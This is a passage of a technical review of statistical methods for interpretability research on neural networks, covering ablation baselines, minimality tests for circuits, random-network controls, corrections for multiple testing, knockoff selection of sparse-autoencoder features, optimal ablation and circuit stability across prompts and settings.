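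### What a raw effect leaves out

Replacing a component's output removes whatever it computed, but it also shifts the network's internal state, and any other shift of the same size might do as much harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these two effects in image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its mean, which amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream. For comparison, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

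In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. MambaVision-T combines attention with another kind of layer called Mamba. Removing one of its blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, or about 170 of the 50,000 test images, and the shuffled vector lowered it by almost exactly as much. Averaged over blocks, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, inside a margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set after a pilot and before the main runs. Most of the ablations' effect here seems to come from the disturbance and not from the loss of the block's computation. The interval is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because when removing a block does so little damage, the difference is very likely to fall within 0.10 anyway. Relative to the damage, the block-specific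 part was about as large as in Swin-T, another vision transformer. Block-specific differences of up to about 0.1 nats also remained in the log-probability of the correct class.

Huang compared the five most influential heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Huang chose the five using half of the copying prompts and measured all the effects on the other half, so chance patterns in the test prompts couldn't influence the choice. The chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats. The middle 90% of the random sets had average effects between −0.033 and 0.113 nats, and none reached 0.412. Four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where ablations might do more damage, so Huang also drew random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. These sets had a higher average effect than the first random sets (0.051 nats compared with 0.029), but again none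 reached 0.412.

The same comparison undermined the stronger claim that the five heads are specialised for copying. If they were, removing them should hurt copying much more than arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats, but 90% of random sets had differences between −0.130 and 0.163. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200.

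Sometimes the random components matter more than the candidates. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data. Removing up to 50 of the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, while removing random heads did. Without this comparison, a reader might have attributed the first result to redundancy throughout the network.

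Random heads aren't idle, though. A single head with head A's effect of 0.004 nats would look unremarkable next to Huang's random sets, although its effect is four standard errors from zero. Comparing a component with ordinary ones shows whether it is unusually important. A test of whether it does anything needs reference components that do nothing, and researchers usually don't know which components those are.

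### The minimality test

Shi and colleagues get round this by making their own reference components. Their minimality test asks whether a circuit contains edges it doesn't need. The superfluous edges in the circuit would be the ideal reference, but finding them is the purpose of the test. So they add edges that presumably aren't needed and measure what happens when they take them away again:

1. Start with the circuit, keeping everything outside it ablated. Add a random path from the model's input to its output that contains at least one new edge.
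2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it, and record the mean absolute change in the task score.
3. Repeat this with new random paths to build the reference distribution. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 edges for each of two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the others.
4. Remove the edge in question from the original circuit and count how many of the reference changes its own change exceeds.
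5. Test whether the edge's chance of exceeding a random reference edge is above 90%.
6. Apply a Bonferroni correction by dividing the significance level, here 5%, by the number of edges tested.

If $\delta(e^*)$ is the change from removing the edge in question and $\delta(e^I)$ the change from removing a random added edge, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; P\big(\delta(e^*)>\delta(e^I)\big)>0.9.$$

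The null hypothesis is therefore that the edge matters. Rejecting it means declaring the edge unnecessary, and a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis for any of the circuit's edges.

Suppose a circuit has 100 edges and the researcher draws 1,000 reference edges. An edge exactly at the 90% boundary would beat 900 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If she tested only one edge, at the 5% level, she would call it unnecessary when it beat fewer than about 884. The Bonferroni correction for 100 tests lowers the level to 0.05% and the cut-off to about 869. An edge that beats 880 is therefore called unnecessary when tested alone but not when tested with 99 others. The correction makes it harder to call an edge unnecessary, and so easier for a circuit to pass, whereas it usually makes it harder to claim that a component has an effect.

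The 90% threshold also means that an edge counts as unnecessary even if its effect is larger than those of 850 of the 1,000 reference edges, which presumably do nothing. An edge that is no different from the references has about a 13% chance of ranking high enough to avoid being counted as unnecessary. In a circuit with many superfluous edges, the test should identify most of them and miss a few.

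Shi and colleagues applied the test to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Both passed, as did a circuit for continuing repeated text. The two GPT-2 circuits failed. One performs the greater-than task with the years, and the other performs indirect-object identification, in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

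To find out how much of these two circuits was dispensable, they removed edges cumulatively, starting with those whose removal changed the score least. About 50% of the greater-than edges and 20% of the indirect-object edges could be removed with little change in how closely the circuit matched the full model. This is better evidence than the separate tests because it shows that the circuit doesn't need any of these edges even when all of them are removed together. However, the rest of the model was ablated, so an edge that does nothing in the circuit could still have an effect in the intact model.

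### When the references are too quiet or too loud

The sixth circuit, Docstring, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. According to the main text, it passes the minimality test, yet Shi and colleagues could remove some of its edges without harm. They attribute this to the reference effects all being approximately zero. If removing a random added edge changes the score by 0.00001, an edge with an effect of 0.0001 exceeds every reference but may still be far too small to matter. An appendix contradicts the main text, reporting that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the references, so the reasoning behind the example is more secure than the result.

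The components used as references can also have effects of their own. The minimality test assumes that a random path adds nothing useful to the circuit, but published circuits may leave out parts that help. The greater-than circuit outscored the full model on only 7% of inputs, while an equally good circuit should do so on about half. A random path might restore some of what is missing, so removing it would hurt performance, and genuine edges of the circuit would look unnecessary by comparison.

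In another test, Shi and colleagues compared knocking out a whole circuit with knocking out random circuits of the same size. Knocking out the Docstring circuit was significantly worse when they drew the random circuits from the rest of the model, but not when they drew them from the entire model. Random circuits from the entire model can include edges of the Docstring circuit, so some of the circuits presumed to do nothing probably had part of its effect.

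*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons. For each of 16 constructs, the study ablates the neurons thought to carry it and compares the rise in loss with the rise from ablating random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons that the network depends on heavily, which gave the reference distribution a long tail, and its spread kept growing with the number of sets. The study therefore bases its main claim on the difference in nats from the average random set, without dividing by the spread.

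The number of references also limits how small a p-value can be. If $b$ of $B$ references score at least as high as the candidate, the usual formula is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

Adding 1 to both counts treats the candidate as one more draw from the reference distribution, which it is under the null hypothesis. With $B$ references, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, even if the candidate has a larger effect than all of them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares ablating a chosen direction in a layer's activations with ablating 500 random directions, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

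This limit matters more when there are many tests. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, 8 of the 16 sets of neurons did more damage at the end of training than all 320 random sets. The study used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Multiplying 1/321 by 16 gives 0.0498, so 320 random sets were just enough for a result below 0.05. The other eight sets of neurons are unresolved, and may well have effects smaller than the damage from an unlucky random set.

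Testing 10,000 features separately, with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, requires at least 199,999 references for any feature to pass. For tests of single heads, a model may have too few heads to serve as references. Comparing one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/144, or about 0.007, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all 144 heads raises that to 1.

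### Networks that cannot contain the mechanism

A researcher can also run her whole analysis on a network that has never learned the task, instead of looking for idle components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

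The paper gives a counterpart from AI. It runs 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and correlates many summaries of the model's activations with whether the review is positive. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, though the network has learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests would remove this artefact, but it wouldn't help where a random network gives a strong result for a real reason. For those cases, the paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised ones as the reference, then computing the p-value with the formula above.

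The paper tries this on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. Random layers don't erase the words of a review, so a probe can learn for itself which words are positive. Doing better than guessing is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned something about sentiment, although the result doesn't show that it learned nothing.

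Each kind of randomisation tests a different claim, because it destroys some things and preserves others:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What beating this reference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and inputs | Training produced the result |
| The layers, but not the token embeddings | Architecture, inputs and embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
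| One block | All other trained weights | The result depends on what that block learned |
| The axes of a layer's activation space, by a random rotation | Everything a linear probe could read from the layer | The result depends on particular neurons |
| Which label belongs to which input | The network and its activations | The activations are associated with the labels |

The paper's geography experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, explain about 45% of the variance on their own. After they pass through random layers, the figure falls to about 38%. The trained layers do better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. So the later layers add geographical information, but comparing them with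 guessing would have attributed to them information that was already in the embeddings.

Studies can combine several references to rule out different artefacts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts pairs of neurons in different models that respond to the same inputs, and finds more of them in larger models. Untrained networks didn't reproduce this trend, which suggests that it doesn't come merely from having more neurons to match. Scrambling which input went with which activation preserved each neuron's overall pattern of activity, but the count fell to between 20 and 100 with no systematic growth. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) argues that whatever a shuffling method preserves defines the null hypothesis, so no method is best for every question. That paper is about brain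 recordings, but the same holds for neural networks.

Even a random network does something to its inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for sparse-autoencoder features do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. One possible explanation in the paper is that random networks preserve or even amplify structure in their inputs. A feature that scores no higher than features in a random network may still be real, but there is no evidence that training created it.

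Full randomisation has the opposite weakness for ablations. A freshly initialised language model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, whatever the prompt, so removing a head barely changes the log-probability of the correct token. Almost any head in a trained model would beat that reference, just as the Docstring edges beat their reference. Shuffled perturbations of the trained network, like those of Kousar and Zia, seem more useful here because the network still has a behaviour to disrupt. *Dead Salmons* itself calls removing such artefacts a low bar.

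### Ten thousand features at the 5% level

A sparse autoencoder can easily have 10,000 features. If none of them affects the output and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, she should expect 500 significant results. If 200 features do have an effect, and each of these has an 80% chance of reaching significance, she should expect 160 true positives and 490 false ones (5% of the other 9,800). About three quarters of her 650 findings would be false.

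With a Bonferroni correction, she tests each feature at 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, but it also raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.6 standard errors. An effect with an 80% chance of passing the original threshold has only about a 4% chance of passing the corrected one, so she would find about 8 of the 200.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise. It allows some false positives but limits the share of findings that they are expected to make up. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

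$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{N}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the target rate. It then selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. If the features were all idle, about $Np$ of them would have p-values below any given $p$, so the rule keeps this number below a fraction $q$ of the number selected. With $q$ at 10%, the cut-off in this example would settle at a p-value of about 0.0006.

| Rule | Real effects found (of 200) | False positives | Real effects missed |
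|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, uncorrected | 160 | 490 | 40 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 8 | 0.05 | 192 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 52 | 6 | 148 |

The last column matters most for minor components. Every rule leaves out some features that have real effects, and the stricter rules leave out more.

With about 3.7 times as many prompts as a single test requires, the researcher could detect an effect with 80% power after correcting for 10,000 tests. For an effect the size of head A's, that means about 18,300 prompts instead of 4,900. To claim that the other features are negligible, she would have to run an equivalence test on each and correct those p-values too.

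*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) calculates how much a Bonferroni correction raises the number of inputs needed to test pairs of neurons. In networks of seven or eight neurons, it tests whether changing one neuron changes another, for every ordered pair. Its signed-rank test can't give a p-value below $2^{-n}$ with $n$ inputs, so a significant result at the 1% level requires at least 7 inputs for one test and 13 after the correction. But if the effect appears on half of the inputs and is exactly zero on the rest, the test needs about 70 inputs for an even chance of detecting it.

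The signed-rank test can't reliably detect an effect that appears on fewer than about 29% of inputs, however much data is used. The test in effect averages the changes two at a time and checks whether more than half of these averages are positive. If 71% of the changes are zero, about half of the pairs contain only zeros, so no more than about half of the averages can be positive. A component that acts only on unusual inputs could easily fall below the 29% limit.

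The Bonferroni correction also assumes that the researcher has fixed the list of tests in advance, but people who search for circuits often look at the first results before deciding what to ablate next. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes uncertainty estimates that remain valid under this kind of adaptive search.

False discovery rate control also depends on the choice of null hypothesis. If the null is an effect of exactly zero, and almost every component has some tiny effect, then almost every discovery is true and the guarantee is of little use. Testing whether each component's effect exceeds a margin, rather than whether it differs from zero, would limit the share of selected components whose effects are too small to matter.

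### Knockoffs and the features they leave out

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate by giving every candidate its own artificial counterpart. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, that were associated with positive or negative labels on sentences from film reviews. From the 32,768 sparse autoencoder features in one layer, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation and recorded their activations on 4,096 labelled sentences.

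A knockoff is a random copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without looking at the labels. Swapping a feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Enkhbayar fitted one logistic regression to the 512 features and 512 knockoffs together, with a penalty on large coefficients, and compared each feature's coefficient $\beta_j$ with its knockoff's coefficient $\tilde\beta_j$:

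$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If a feature has nothing to add about the label, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j\le-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have $W_j\ge t$. The method selects every feature with $W_j$ at or above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

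With $q$ at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have had a statistic of −0.158 or below, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information relevant to the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method limits false positives among the 129 features it selected but gives no guarantee about the 383 it left out. A feature with a statistic of 0.15 fell just short of the threshold, and the procedure doesn't show that it has no effect.

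The published numbers give some reason to think that some of those 383 may have an effect. If they were all useless, their statistics would be symmetric around zero before selection, and removing the largest positive ones would make the average slightly negative. The average was instead +0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero if the statistics are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, so this is only weak evidence.

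The test may also have had little power. How much the method makes knockoffs differ from their originals depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some features are nearly linear combinations of others. Enkhbayar's settings allow the difference to be as low as 0.004. At that value, a feature with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.996 with its knockoff, and regression could hardly distinguish the two.

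A redundant feature can also count as null even though it carries signal, because the null hypothesis for knockoffs is that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known. If two features fire on the same negative words, each may add nothing once the other is known, even though either one alone would predict the label well.

Enkhbayar writes that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false positives, but the false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, and the share in any one run can be higher. The knockoffs also come from a normal distribution, while sparse-autoencoder features are zero on most inputs and, in most such autoencoders, never negative. Swapping a feature with its knockoff would therefore visibly change the data, so the 10% figure is approximate at best. Enkhbayar interprets features with strongly negative statistics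 as misleading, but the method relies on useless features getting negative values by chance.

Even a perfect version of this analysis wouldn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output, because the labels describe the reviews. A feature can track sentiment without any later layer using it, and a feature unrelated to sentiment can have a large effect on the next token. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the labels doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

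Random ablations would suit the method well. If the researcher flips an independent coin for each component to decide whether to keep or ablate it, she knows the exact distribution of these choices, and a second set of flips gives perfect knockoffs. With the model's output as the response, a component is null only if ablating it never changes the output, whichever other components are ablated. The guarantee would hold even if the regression ignored interactions between components, but those interactions would add noise, as with head R earlier, so the method could easily fail to select minor components.

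## Whether the result depends on the ablation, the prompts and the analyst's choices

Equivalence tests, Bayes factors and reference distributions can't correct a measured effect if the wrong quantity was measured. Large effects often survive a change of method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* knocks out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced performance by 40.6 on a percentage scale, and replacing them with averages reduced it by 36.3. This difference of about 4 matters little when the drop is about 40, but it would obscure a drop of 1.

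### What goes in the component's place

A network has no setting for "this component is absent", so every ablation has to write some value in its place.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | Everything the component writes, including any part that never varies |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs | Variation between inputs |
| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | The link between its value and the current input |
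| Counterfactual | Its value on an edited version of the same prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Variation between inputs |

A small effect therefore means something different in each row. In the greater-than task, copying a head's activation from the 1901 version of a prompt removes the head's information about the year 1973, but not the information that the prompt is about a war or that a year comes next. A head that supplies only this remaining information would show no effect.

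*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the network was using, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. The later layers may then process the input as if it were a different one, or end up in a state that never occurred in training.

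Suppose a head writes a single number, $a$, which is 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. Later layers respond identically to 4 and 6, so they use no information from $a$. But any other value lowers the log-probability of the correct token by 0.1 nats for each unit of distance between $a$ and the nearer of 4 and 6.

| Ablation | Replacement | Distance from a familiar value | Measured effect |
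|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 0.4 nats |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 0.1 nats |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | 4 or 6 | 0 | 0 |

With zero ablation, this head looks about as important as the five most influential heads in Huang's copying task. That result can mislead, and using more prompts wouldn't fix it, because they would only narrow the interval around 0.4. Mean ablation can mislead too, because it replaces the head's output with 5, a value the head never produces.

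Resampling always inserts a value that the head does produce, but the value may contradict the rest of the prompt. If a head indicates which of two names is the right answer, about half of the random draws will indicate the wrong one. The measured effect then includes the harm from adding wrong information as well as the harm from losing the right information. Li and Janson also point out that the other components in a network nearly determine any one component's output. Almost any replacement therefore produces a combination of activations that has never occurred in the network, even if each value has occurred separately.

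### Why small effects are sensitive to the replacement

For a small change, the effect on a prompt is roughly the slope of the output with respect to the activation, $g(x)$, times the change in the activation. If the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt and has an average of $\bar r$, the signed mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\approx \mathrm{Cov}(g,a)+\mathbb{E}[g]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-\bar r\big).$$

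The covariance is positive if the component tends to be more active on the prompts where its activity helps more. The other term disappears under mean and resample ablation, because $\bar r$ then equals the component's own average. It remains under zero ablation and adds the contribution of the component's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly splits each head's output into a part averaged over prompts and a part that varies with the input.

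*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimates both terms for sparse-autoencoder features. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama figure comes from only 23 estimates. So in the two larger models, zero ablation of a feature mostly measured the contribution of its average activation.

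The average KL divergence depends on the type of ablation because KL grows with the square of a small change in the activation. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to the activation on every prompt, and the activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average KL is then proportional to $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation, $2\sigma^2$ under resampling and $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ under zero ablation. For an activation that is 4 or 6 with equal probability, the ratio is 1 to 2 to 26. A KL margin therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher also says which ablation it applies to.

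An experiment on vision transformers shows how much the result can depend on the ablation. These models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. Some also have a few "registers", extra tokens with no position in the image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) zeroed the four registers of DINOv3 after every layer, and classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they instead replaced the registers with their averages, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images, accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.1%.

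Mean replacement can detect a real dependence, because using it on the summary token cut accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing did. In DINOv3, however, the register replacements hardly changed the patch tokens' features, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed at 0.998 or above (1 means the same direction). The older DINOv2 with registers is a better test because the replacements changed its features more, lowering the similarity to about 0.95. Its accuracy still stayed within 0.5 points of the original. These networks evidently need plausible values in the registers, but the values needn't come from the current image for the tasks that Parodi and colleagues tested, which used fixed features.

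The choice of replacement value matters even more when a researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else, as Shi and colleagues did in their minimality test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when applied to the components behind a prediction. When only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if the other components were zeroed and in 3% if they were resampled. Zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that made the answer less likely, so the circuit looks better than it is.

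Sometimes the code ablates something other than the intended component. Each attention layer ends with a matrix that mixes the outputs of all its heads. Huang warns that a natural way to code "zero out this head" zeroes some of the numbers that come out of that matrix. Every head in the layer contributes to those numbers, so the measured effect isn't the effect of any one head.

### Optimal ablation

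Li and Janson propose replacing the component with whichever constant leaves the network's predictions closest to the original:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \ell(a),\qquad \ell(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;a)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's prediction and $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean.

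No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant replacement. A constant $a$, such as zero or the mean, has a loss of $\ell(a)$, which is at least the minimum of $\ell$. A random value $A$, drawn independently of the prompt, has an expected loss equal to the average of $\ell(A)$ over the draws, which can't be below that minimum. The argument doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt and may still contain useful information about it.

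Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating single heads and MLP layers. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so they attribute all the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the loss that a conventional ablation measures for a typical component on this task is damage from the replacement.

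Optimal ablation also ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation only modestly, because counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. For circuits of 1,000 edges, replacing the excluded parts with optimal constants gave a loss 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using resampled values.

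Their experiment on factual recall is more relevant to small effects. They hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored parts of GPT-2 XL to see how much of the lost probability came back. When they hid the subject with random noise, restoring a group of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered 7.0% on average, for groups centred on layers 15 to 23. When they hid it with an optimal constant, the average for the same groups fell to 1.7%, while recovery from the strongest group rose from 20.2% to 42.6%. A string of small effects across many layers may therefore come largely from how the researcher corrupts the input.

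Whether a small optimal-ablation effect is better evidence of negligibility depends on the claim. A small effect shows that some constant can replace the component, so the network doesn't need the component's prompt-specific information to make nearly the same predictions on this task. An engineer can use that result by deleting the head and adding the constant to a bias. If she deletes the head without adding anything, she needs to know the effect of zero ablation, even if that effect comes entirely from spoofing.

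Optimal ablation is also a more lenient test. If mean ablation already gives a KL below the margin, the optimal constant must too, so fitting it is useful when the other ablations exceed the margin and the researcher suspects spoofing. Because the constant is chosen to do the least damage, it might make the network use a mechanism it didn't use before. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. However, networks do compensate for missing components, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

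The constant has to be fitted on some prompts and tested on others, or its loss will look too low. Any constant whose loss on the new prompts is below the margin is enough to support the claim that the component's effect is negligible, even if a better constant exists. But a loss above zero doesn't show that the component's information matters, because the search may have missed the best constant, and even the best constant can give later layers slightly misleading input.

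Little independent evidence about optimal ablation seems to have appeared since 2024. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and lists optimal ablation among the alternatives, but reruns its experiments only with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves optimal ablation for future work. Nobody appears to have tested whether optimal ablation distinguishes components with known small effects from idle ones better than mean ablation does.

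### How much the answer changes with the prompts

In Méloux and colleagues' exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. They report no separate results for edges with means near zero, although those edges are the hardest to classify.

The larger an edge's coefficient, the more prompts are needed to distinguish its effect from zero. An estimate from $n$ prompts typically lies $\sqrt n / c$ standard errors from zero, where $c$ is the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, 100 prompts put the estimate 20 standard errors from zero. Head A from the earlier examples has a coefficient of 25, so it needed 10,000 prompts to reach 4 standard errors.

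Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Exact effects were too slow to compute for this, so they used a gradient approximation, whose errors add to the variation. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56 overall:

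| Model | Greater-than | Indirect object | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Two circuits of 20 edges with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges. The perfect score for GPT-2 small means less than it would for a larger circuit, because its agreement circuit has only one edge. The low scores for Llama on indirect objects may be weak evidence about good circuits, because the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts.

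Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were more alike when they generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they bootstrapped the data. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap datasets of the same size. The circuits' error rates also differed sharply between the experiments. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the error was 66% with bootstrap datasets and 15% with new ones. Something other than sampling probably changed, so the comparison doesn't show that bootstrapping exaggerates the instability.

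They leave to future work the question of how much variation comes from the inputs and how much from the method. Their results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small allow a rough comparison. Bootstrapping the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.67. On fixed data, simpler or different gradient approximations gave circuits that overlapped with the typical circuit by 0.70, 0.39 and 0.04. Replacing activations with means instead of counterfactual values left the circuit unchanged. In this case, the approximation could matter more than the prompts, and the replacement mattered least. This isn't true in general, because the same change of replacement reduced the overlap to 0.57 for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

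Varying many settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

An edge that a method selects in only some bootstrap datasets can still have an effect well away from zero. Suppose the method keeps a fixed number of the strongest edges, and the last place is between two edges with true effects of 0.0040 and 0.0038, each estimated with a standard error of 0.001. If the errors are independent, the method will choose the weaker edge about 44% of the time, even though both effects are about four standard errors from zero. Bootstrap frequency measures how far an edge is from the method's cut-off, so a researcher who wants to learn about the edge's effect has to bootstrap the effect itself.

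Circuit searches can also give different results on the same data. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, works backwards through the network and removes each edge whose ablation does little harm. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changes only the order in which ACDC processes the heads within each layer, and obtains substantially different circuits. The paper also finds that a gradient method gives different circuits when only the names in the indirect-object prompts change.

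Results can be stable, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its search with three random seeds and different subsets of examples, and reports Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, before calling a circuit stable.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

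Different circuits may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

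The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped with the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that the apparent specialisation is a by-product of the search.

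As a positive control for this negative result, they trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the Pythia models, however, the tests had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so they could have missed any smaller specialisation.

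Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion about the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale registered a plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, varying the search objective, ablation, way of corrupting prompts, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Each of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit produced a standard statement of the circuit's size and location in the model. Two of these combinations, chosen at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers.

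The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but differences in size explain much of this. There were 2,492 circuits with 10 edges and 2,067 with 10,000, and the index for a pair with one of each can't exceed 0.001. From Mahale's counts, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which limits their index to 0.04. A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and considers only whether the statement places the behaviour in early, middle or late layers. Statements differed in 27% of these pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but the choice of settings can still change the conclusion.

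The two studies conflict over whether different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015 and never exceeded 0.047 at any circuit size. But the smallest third of the circuits may have been too close to guessing to agree much more than chance, since accuracy at the low end was 51%. Mahale also doesn't make clear whether all the circuits were scored on the same prompts. The random seed changed which prompts were sampled, and comparing results from different sets of prompts would give a kappa near zero even for identical circuits.

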